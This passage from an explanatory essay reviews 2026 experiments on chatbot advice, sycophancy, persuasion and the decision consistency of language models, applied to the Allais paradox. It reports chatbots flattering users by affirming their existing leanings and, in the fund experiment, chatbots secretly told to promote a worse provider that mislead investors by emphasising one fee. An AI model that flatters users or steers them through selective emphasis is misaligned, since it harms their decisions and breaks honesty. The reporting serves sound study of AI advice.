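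The gap between the groups narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one other task, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, the gap widened by an amount that was also at least marginally significant. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the advice would widen the gap.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share of its considerations that supported that leaning rose from 62% to 77%. The extra sycophancy cancelled the convergence but did not drive people to extremes, and the groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chatbot.

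The most likely explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot passes on useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The groups also moved closer together when it raised a larger share of opposing considerations and stated more facts. People may also discount flattery they expect, since those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. These comparisons are suggestive, because the researchers did not control what the chatbot said in each conversation.

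Other models would probably give similarly slanted advice. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several that powered the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average, though about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The comparison covers only the models' first replies, not how people responded to them.

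### Why moving closer does not mean becoming consistent

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI advice tends to improve people's judgement. The gain in accuracy supports this for tasks with a correct answer, but most tasks had none. If one person gives money away because they are generous and another keeps it because their rent is due, neither would necessarily be better off choosing more like the other. People also felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. That could mean they understood their preferences better, or only that an adviser had agreed with them.

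The 30 tasks also included no pair of choices that could reveal the Allais pattern, and making people's individual choices more alike can either increase or decrease their consistency.

Suppose a user has a 90% chance of choosing A in the first offer and a 90% chance of choosing D in the second, and the two choices are independent. The user follows the sure-thing principle by choosing either A with C or B with D. Now suppose that advice moves both chances closer to 50%, from 90% to 70%.

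| User's usual choices | Follows the principle before advice | Follows it after advice |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 18% | 42% |
| A and C | 82% | 58% |

In this example, which uses invented figures, the first user now follows the principle more than twice as often without understanding it any better, while the second follows it less often. A developer who looked only at users with the Allais pattern could mistake weaker preferences for better reasoning.

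### Convincing advice that changed little

People can think highly of a model's advice and still not act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to win £97 in a lottery and asked how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

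People rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also noticed that it was more sycophantic. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Human advisers openly challenged the person in 3% of conversations, and ChatGPT never did.

The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the evidence that ChatGPT had no effect is weak, because the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference between AI advice and no advice as if there was one. The ChatGPT group gave £4.60 (about 15%) less than the group with no advice, and a larger study might confirm that difference.

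In the two groups that received advice, most people stayed close to their original plans. The amount they named before the conversation accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. Naming an amount may itself have made them more likely to stick to it, much as the Princeton students in the disease problem matched their second answer to their first. The average can also stay the same when people change their choices in opposite directions, as happened in Osnabrück.

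ChatGPT also adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked it to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. So a model's own answer to the Allais problem may be a poor guide to what it would tell a user who has just said that she wants A and D. If it treated her as it treated the donors, it would help her with both choices and say nothing about the conflict. An assistant that agrees with almost everyone hasn't considered whether she would want to know about the conflict, even if its silence may look like respect for her choice.

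Sycophancy may matter more when people's pride is involved. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people discussed a personal conflict with a model. Those whose model was designed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose model was designed to be critical. The experiment didn't test how an ordinary model compares with no advice. Most users' pride is less involved in a choice between gambles than in a quarrel, although someone who has just defended A and D at length might be an exception.

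### A fund that is worse whatever happens

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a choice that had a clear right answer, unlike the one in the donation experiment. One option was better in every possible case, but people had to do some arithmetic to see it. The experiment had 3,700 participants, including those who acted as advisers or represented a bank.

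In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units on each payment plus 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units on each payment plus 3% of the final value.

If an investor pays in x units each time, the final value is proportional to (x − charge per payment) × (1 − share taken at the end). The rest of the formula depends on how the index moves and is the same for both providers. For example:

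- With payments of 50 units, A scores 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and B scores 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, so A is better.
- With payments of 100 units, A scores 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and B scores 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better.

Provider A is better for payments below about 66.7 units, and provider B is better above that. This holds whether the index rises or falls, so a person who picks the other provider violates dominance regardless of their attitude to risk.

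The investors could ask a chatbot for help. It was given the fees and the size of their payments, and was instructed to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Investors did not know about these instructions. In one version, the chatbot was described only as an AI adviser. In another, investors read that their bank provided the chatbot and that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which provider the investor chose, but not which choice would earn it. Other investors had human advisers, who earned a commission if the investor picked the provider they were promoting.

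The table gives the share of investors who chose the better provider. Without advice, the figure was 63.7%.

| Adviser | When promoting the better provider | When promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot prevented nearly two-thirds of the errors that investors made on their own when it gave good advice, and led about two-thirds of investors to the worse provider when it gave bad advice. It was more persuasive than the other participants in both cases. Professional advisers were closer to the chatbot in persuasiveness, especially when promoting the worse provider, though only 200 investors received their advice.

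The chatbot could mislead people without lying. Each provider had one fee that was lower than its rival's, so the chatbot could promote the worse provider by emphasising that fee. An assistant could do the same with the Allais pattern, since it can argue for or against the sure-thing principle without saying anything false.

Disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce the chatbot's influence. But investors who don't know which choice earns the bonus can't tell which recommendation to distrust. A more specific warning, such as "this assistant's developer wants it to recommend consistent choices", might work better, but Greubel and colleagues did not test one that direct. However, labels that identified the sponsored products in the book experiment made no significant difference either.

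Knowing what to do without help only partly protected investors from bad advice. Of those for whom B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did so when either version of the chatbot promoted A. Investors for whom A was better usually chose the worse option without advice, perhaps because they looked only at the percentage taken at the end. Just 28% of them chose A, compared with 74% when the chatbot with no bank behind it promoted A and 86% when the bank's chatbot did.

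Misled users were only slightly less satisfied. On a five-point scale, investors rated the chatbot not backed by a bank 4.08 on average when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A developer therefore could not rely on satisfaction scores alone to detect bad advice from an assistant.

The results also indicate how often a persuasive adviser has to be right. Suppose the chatbot always promotes one provider and picks the better one with probability p. Investors do as well as they would without advice if

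87.2p + 34.4(1 − p) = 63.7,

which gives p of about 0.55. This counts how many people choose the better provider, not how much money they lose. For the two funds, 55% is easy to beat, because the same model identified the better provider in 99% of test cases when the researchers simply asked it to. An assistant that has done the sums should tell the user which provider leaves them with more money and show the calculation.

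Greubel and colleagues suggest a rule that would prevent the opposite kind of advice. A firm should not recommend a product that never does better than an equivalent one and sometimes does worse, unless the firm can document something about the client that reverses the ranking. Developers could hold an assistant to the same rule.

The experiment still differs from correcting a user in two ways. Investors had not stated a choice before they asked for advice, and people may be harder to persuade once they have committed to one. The experiment also did not include a chatbot instructed simply to help, so the results show how far investors will follow a chatbot that promotes one provider, but not what an ordinary assistant would have recommended.

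### Whether people follow the reasons or the adviser

An investor who follows good advice without understanding it still ends up with more money. With the Allais pattern, a user's reason for switching matters more, because Gilboa's test depends on what the user thinks of the analysis. A user who switches only because the assistant recommended it has not judged the analysis.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these motives in three experiments on everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants indicated what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the generous one.

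In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured one option or the other. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a human philosopher with a PhD. Participants considered the philosopher more trustworthy than the AI, yet the advice influenced both groups about equally.

In the second experiment, 490 people first used a chatbot that gave either useful answers or nonsense. For example, it told one person who asked about teammates not doing their share that daily interpretive dance might help. The chatbot then gave both groups sensible advice about a dilemma they had already answered. People who had seen the nonsense trusted the chatbot much less, but its advice changed their answers just as much.

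The adviser's reputation therefore made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the researchers varied the reasons instead. The chatbot told 663 people to choose the selfish option, which in the laptop dilemma meant selling for the higher price. It gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points towards the generous option, though the researchers had not predicted this.

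Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice contains anything obviously wrong and defer to it if it seems good enough. They mention a recent study by Krügel and colleagues that also found that adding a justification to a chatbot's moral advice did not make the advice more persuasive.

That conclusion may be a little too strong. The published averages imply that people moved about 10 points after advice with good reasons and 7 points after advice without reasons. The difference could be due to chance, but an experiment of this size could also miss a real difference that small. The advice without reasons also restated the situation, including the chance to sell the laptop for $300. The extra money is the main reason to break the promise, so readers could easily supply that reason themselves.

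This may explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found that information mattered so much in political arguments, where the model can tell people things they haven't heard. The Allais problem is probably in between. Users know all the sums and odds, but many won't have noticed that 89 of the 100 tickets pay the same whichever option they choose, so a good explanation could add something that a bare recommendation doesn't.

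An assistant that says "I'd take C" risks getting agreement before the user has thought about the reasons. It would be better to explain the conflict first and wait for the user's response before recommending anything. The assistant could then offer a similar pair of gambles with different sums to check whether the user accepted the argument or only followed the recommendation. A user who accepted the argument can apply it to the new pair.

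Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau, Cheung and others, which found that people readily took a model's advice on personal matters but that their well-being did not improve. If this holds for personal advice in general, a developer can't justify an assistant that corrects inconsistent choices just by showing that most users follow its advice.

### What carries over to the Allais pattern

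The fund experiment gives the strongest support for correcting violations of dominance. Investors wanted as much money as possible, so the chatbot could work out the right answer from the fees. But no calculation from the stated odds shows whether a user with the Allais pattern should give up A, D or neither.

It is also uncertain how many of these users an assistant could persuade. In the fund experiment, the share choosing the better provider differed by 53 percentage points depending on which provider the chatbot promoted. The estimated gap between the two one-sided advisers in Osnabrück was 44 points, before allowing for wavering. These figures measure different things, but both suggest that the side the adviser takes could decide the choice for a large minority of users. Someone who has thought carefully about certainty might be harder to persuade than an investor who was unsure about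 fees. But an Allais user can't check the chatbot's advice with a calculator, as the investor could have.

If people act most readily on views they already hold, as the petition results suggest, an assistant that argued for C would have most success with users who already found the sure-thing principle attractive. Some of these users would be correcting a mistake by their own standards. Others might like the principle in general but want an exception for a guaranteed million, as some participants in the Ohio experiment may have. The assistant could easily talk them out of an exception they would otherwise have kept.

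The developer's instructions probably matter more than the way a user phrases a request. Without special instructions, the chatbots in the advice experiments mostly supported what people already wanted to do and changed their choices only modestly. When told to promote one side, models changed choices by 20 points or more in several experiments. An assistant told to "help users be consistent" could therefore behave very differently from one told only to help, even when answering the same question.

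To measure this directly, researchers could combine the designs of these experiments. People would make both Allais choices for real money and then ask an assistant to help them plan. Researchers would randomly assign the assistant to help without comment, point out the conflict, argue for giving up A, or argue for giving up D. A control group would have no conversation. If similar numbers of people gave up A and D when the assistant argued for each, their choices would reflect the assistant's instructions more than their own preferences. If most people resisted one argument but accepted the other, and stuck to those decisions when retested later, the assistant would have helped them learn something about what they want.

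## Whether an assistant can tell a mistake from a preference

If an assistant knew which inconsistent choices were mistakes, it could correct those and leave the others alone. But it has little evidence besides what the user chose and what the user says about the choice.

### What the choices leave open

The common ratio effect shows how little a person's choices alone can prove about whether they made a mistake. Suppose someone chooses $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but chooses a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. These choices violate the independence axiom if the person cares only about the money they receive.

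*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* shows that the same choices satisfy independence if an outcome also includes which option the person took and what the other one would have paid. If each option has its own draw, there are four possible combinations:

| The $4,000 option would pay | The $3,000 option would pay | Chance in the first offer | Chance in the second offer |
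|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $3,000 | 80% | 5% |
| $4,000 | nothing | 0% | 15% |
| nothing | $3,000 | 20% | 20% |
| nothing | nothing | 0% | 60% |

The independence axiom applies only when both options are mixed with the same third gamble. When outcomes are described only as money, the second offer mixes each of the first offer's options with the same gamble, "nothing". In the fuller description, that third gamble includes the option the person took and what they missed, so it differs between the options. The axiom therefore doesn't require the two choices to match.

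The paper uses a formula from regret theory, but some invented figures make the point more simply. Suppose a person values money at face value, but missing out on $1,000 feels as bad to them as losing $100, missing out on $3,000 feels as bad as losing $2,000, and missing out on $4,000 feels as bad as losing $3,000. The four options are then worth:

- $3,000 for sure: $3,000 − (80% × $100) = $2,920.
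- An 80% chance of $4,000: $3,200 − (20% × $2,000) = $2,800.
- A 20% chance of $4,000: $800 − (20% × $2,000) = $400.
- A 25% chance of $3,000: $750 − (5% × $100) − (15% × $3,000) = $295.

This person chose the better option both times. An assistant that sees only the two choices can't tell this person apart from someone who made the same choices by mistake.

The assistant can't rule out chance either. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite two papers showing that randomness can produce the common ratio effect even in someone who obeys expected utility theory. Suppose someone slightly prefers the $3,000 option in both offers but sometimes picks the other one. The smaller probabilities in the second offer bring the two options closer in value, so the person slips more often. If they take the $3,000 option 80% of the time in the first offer and 59% in the second, they will show the common ratio effect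 about 33% of the time and its reverse about 12%.

### Why some redescriptions should not count

Adding might-have-beens to the outcomes can make almost any choices look consistent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* gives an example with three gambles, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability. In dollars, they are:

- X: $2, $4 or $9.
- Y: $1, $6 or $8.
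- Z: $3, $5 or $7.

Suppose a person choosing between any two of the gambles X, Y and Z always takes the one more likely to pay the larger amount. With separate draws, X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of Y against Z and of Z against X. The person therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which violates transitivity. But if outcomes include what the rejected gamble would have paid, taking X instead of Y is a different option from taking X instead of Z, and the preferences no longer form a cycle.

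If we allowed every redescription of this kind, no choices could break an axiom, and the axioms couldn't help anyone make a decision. Even a framing effect would count as consistent, because a patient could want "an operation that 90% survive" and not want "an operation that kills 10%". The new description also doesn't protect the person from a money pump, because a trader could still charge for each swap around the cycle.

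A reasonable limit is to count an extra feature only if the person still cares about it on reflection and it helps to predict their other choices. An assistant can check the second condition when a user says that regret explains their choices, by describing a version of the second offer in which one draw decides both gambles. Of 100 tickets, 25 pay $3,000 if the user chose the $3,000 option, and 20 of those same 25 pay $4,000 if the user chose the $4,000 option. With the invented figures, the $3,000 option is now worth $730 and the $4,000 option $700, so we would expect the user to switch to the $3,000 option. If they would still take the chance of $4,000, this kind of regret probably isn't the reason for their choices, although a taste for certainty still could be.

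### Tests for choices that could be better

Economists face a similar problem when they advise governments on taxes or nudges meant to protect people from their own errors. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. They prefer "improvable" to "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for a busy person and still lead to a worse choice than careful calculation would. The concept suits an AI assistant, which can often do the calculation with almost no effort from the user.

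In their account, a decision can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options, has the wrong aims or fails to pick the option that best serves those aims. They doubt that evidence could ever prove someone's aims wrong. If a person knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further facts could refute them. The same is true of a user who makes the Allais choices because they value a guarantee, and who understands every figure.

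Bernheim and colleagues list several signs that researchers use to identify improvable choices. An assistant could look for most of these signs in conversation, with varying success.

| Sign | What an assistant could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The person misunderstands an option | Ask the user what each option pays and how likely each payment is | A user can know the figures and still choose badly |
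| Something impairs the person's thinking | Ask whether the user is tired or in a hurry, and suggest waiting | The assistant sees little of the user's situation |
| The person reverses a choice | Ask again later, or with different wording | The user may hardly care which option they get |
| The choices break an axiom | Compare the choices and show the conflict | The user may reject the axiom, and the conflict doesn't show which choice to change |
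| One option dominates the one chosen | Work out what each option pays | The user may care about something the calculation leaves out |

Some researchers also treat a choice as suspect if it goes against expert opinion, but this test doesn't help with the Allais pattern because experts disagree about it.

A positive result on one of these tests is a reason to doubt that a choice reflects what the person wants. The choice may still be bad after a negative result, because each test checks for only one kind of problem. Bernheim and colleagues consider false alarms worse than missed errors, since a false alarm could lead a government to overrule a choice that was right for the person. An assistant can accept more false alarms if it only asks a question than if it argues for a change.

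They tested the first sign in an experiment with 999 people, who chose between a fixed sum and a chance of winning $30, or between the same options with both probabilities cut to a fifth. Before each choice, two-thirds of the participants filled in a table showing how likely each payment was, and 11% of the tables for these gambles contained an error. Overall, people chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often when the probabilities were small, which is the common ratio effect. The difference was also 15 points when the tables were correct but only 8 points when they contained errors, so misreading the options doesn't explain the effect.

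The researchers also used choices with a right answer to find out how many errors the tables missed. These looked like the gambles, but every ticket in an option paid the same amount, which participants had to calculate from a formula. Anyone who wanted more money should have picked the larger sum. About a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. If a user correctly repeats the odds when an assistant asks, the assistant has ruled out one kind of error, but the user may still fail to use the figures properly.

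Asking users how confident they are works less well. If we discard every choice that people rated below 50 out of 100 for confidence, the common ratio effect gets stronger, at 19 points. Among the discarded choices, the effect is reversed, and people chose the safer option 15 points more often when the probabilities were small. In a follow-up experiment, 600 people gave reasons for their doubts. For half of the gambles they were asked about, a top-rated reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble. A top-rated reason suggested that they thought they could have made a better decision only 22% of the time. An assistant would learn more by asking users what they are unsure about than by asking how sure they are.

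Another method is to look for the same pattern in a setting where it is clearly an error. A pattern similar to the common ratio effect appeared in choices without risk, at 14 points compared with 17 for the gambles, but it became much weaker when people understood that those choices involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that many participants had confused the two kinds of task, so the resemblance does not show that the effect is a mistake when people really are gambling.

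Of these signs, a misread figure and a dominated option give an assistant the strongest reasons to speak up. If the user's choices fit the Allais pattern, the assistant still needs to hear from the user to tell whether they reflect a mistake or a preference.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

The obvious next step is to ask the user to explain their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can do this. They had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. One copy of the model saw only the person's earlier choices, and another saw only their instructions.

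The copy that saw the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the copy that saw the instructions predicted 71%. With no information about the person, the model got 65% right. Two earlier choices could be as useful as the written instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal Allais-type patterns.

Ellis and Huang also counted how many Allais-type patterns each person showed, from zero to four, including reverse patterns. The two copies did about equally well for people who showed none. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points for the copy with the instructions and 2.6 points for the copy with the choices. Their estimates imply accuracy of about 61% from instructions and 68% from choices for someone with all four patterns.

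The users whose choices an assistant would most want to ask about therefore find it hardest to describe what they want. Ellis and Huang suggest that these users' preferences may have more parts to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to describe how much they value different sums, while someone who violates it may also have to describe how they treat probabilities. If such a user answers "I don't know, it just feels right", the assistant shouldn't take this as evidence of a mistake. Mongin's test of rationality, based on whether people can defend general rules, may also underrate people who have a settled preference but can't put it into words.

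The assistant could ask for one or two more choices instead. To find out whether certainty matters to a user who shows the Allais pattern, it could replace the guaranteed million with a 95% chance of a million, adjust the other options to match, and see whether the pattern disappears. It could then suggest a description, such as "You seem willing to give up a lot for a guarantee, but not for a small improvement in the odds", and ask whether that is right. When Claude wrote descriptions based on people's earlier choices, another copy of the model used them to predict 73% of the new choices correctly. These descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those people wrote themselves. But a user might agree with a fluent description that is wrong, so the assistant should check it against a new choice.

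People are also poor judges of which method suits them. Among those for whom one copy was more accurate, only 56% picked that copy to choose for them, which is not reliably better than chance. Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4. But when the earlier choices and the instructions pointed to different options, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. An assistant that notices such a disagreement should probably tell the user, since it may mean that the user doesn't endorse their own choices.

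These results don't show that past choices reveal what people would want on reflection. Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's next choice, so a model that learned someone's mistakes and predicted more of them would score well. When given the past choices, Claude also did no better than a standard expected utility model fitted to the same choices, which got 75% right. An expected utility model can explain an Allais pattern only as random error, so Claude's higher score when given the choices isn't evidence that it understood why some people value certainty.

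### How consistent the models are

If a model is going to tell users that their choices conflict, it seems fair to ask how consistent its own choices are. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* points out that consistency checks are especially useful where nobody has a list of correct answers.

Most models do well on transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on pairs of gambles. They found substantial evidence of violations in only 11 cases, all involving versions Meta had tuned for chat or following instructions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, passed checks for transitivity. On average, a single ranking for each model and topic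 predicted 94% of that model's other choices.

The models in those studies only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, carry out the tasks they chose, such as answering a question or starting a piece of office work. The more capable models had fewer circular preferences. Some of the remaining cycles may come from how researchers combine answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a model can appear to have circular preferences if it switches between several rankings that are each consistent. A user of such a model could get different advice from one conversation to the next.

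Independence has caused more trouble. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that answered at once often violated the axioms, while models that reasoned first obeyed them more often. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites similar findings and research showing that money pumps work on language models.

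In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments by answering with a single letter. The models rejected dominated investments, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another. These changes could reverse a choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

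Framing effects are larger. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four problems similar to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. In some conditions, the models could first read cards with more information about the two options. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option in the gain version than in the loss version.

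| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

With no cards, the wording strongly affected every model. The improvement with cards is harder to interpret, because most of the information counted against the gamble and could have pushed a model towards the safe option in both versions. These models also answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, found that wording affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models.

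Newer models are still sensitive to wording when they give advice, which is more open-ended than a choice between two letters. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. Across seven models, the change of wording altered the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The recommendation switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the odds were worded as success to "no" when they were worded as failure.

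When the researchers restated the probabilities in a standard form, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7% in a test with three of the models. Developers could build this step into an assistant. Labs have since released stronger models than any in these tests, and the newer models are probably more consistent, since consistency tended to improve with capability and reasoning.

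### Whether an inconsistent adviser can give a sound argument

A model that breaks an axiom can still give a sound argument for it, because soundness depends only on whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. Savage chose A and D before he worked through the tickets, and this didn't make his reasoning any worse. When a model points out that 89 of the 100 tickets pay the same whichever option the user takes, the user can check this against the table and decide whether those tickets should matter without knowing what the model would choose.

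Understanding an argument is also different from acting on it, for both models and people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B summaries of scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models then showed loss aversion in their own choices, even though the text described it as a bias, and showed more of it when the summarized paper reported a stronger effect. The researchers had told the models to use only the information provided, so the models may partly have been following that instruction. Still, a model's own choice after a discussion of the Allais pattern may depend more on the text it has just read than on the merits of the arguments.

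An assistant's consistency matters more when the user has to rely on its judgement. The assistant decides which conflicts to mention and may suggest which choice to change. If its advice depends on whether the user wrote "a 60% chance of success" or "a 40% chance of failure", two people with the same problem could get different suggestions, and neither could tell from a single conversation that the wording had affected the advice.

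Consistency isn't enough either, because a consistent model may only be applying its own attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise the average payout. In Allais's problem, such a model would choose B and D, and so would tell the user to give up the guaranteed million. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment were cautious to some degree, and a sufficiently cautious model would recommend A and C. A payout-maximising model and a cautious one could both satisfy every axiom and still correct the same user in opposite directions, with neither correction based on what the user wants.

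Users may not notice that the advice reflects the model's attitude rather than their own. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. On average, the predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to expect it to choose as they would. Someone who expects a model to share their tastes may rely too much on "I'd take C" as a guide to their own preference.

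Developers can test whether an assistant can tell a mistake from a preference before release by giving the model the same user's choices many times, changing the order of the options and the wording but not the facts. If the model always finds the conflict but varies in which choice it recommends giving up, the assistant can show the conflict and the arithmetic behind it but shouldn't recommend a solution. If the recommendation stays the same, developers should next change what the user says about certainty and risk. If the advice still doesn't change, the model is not responding to the user's preferences.
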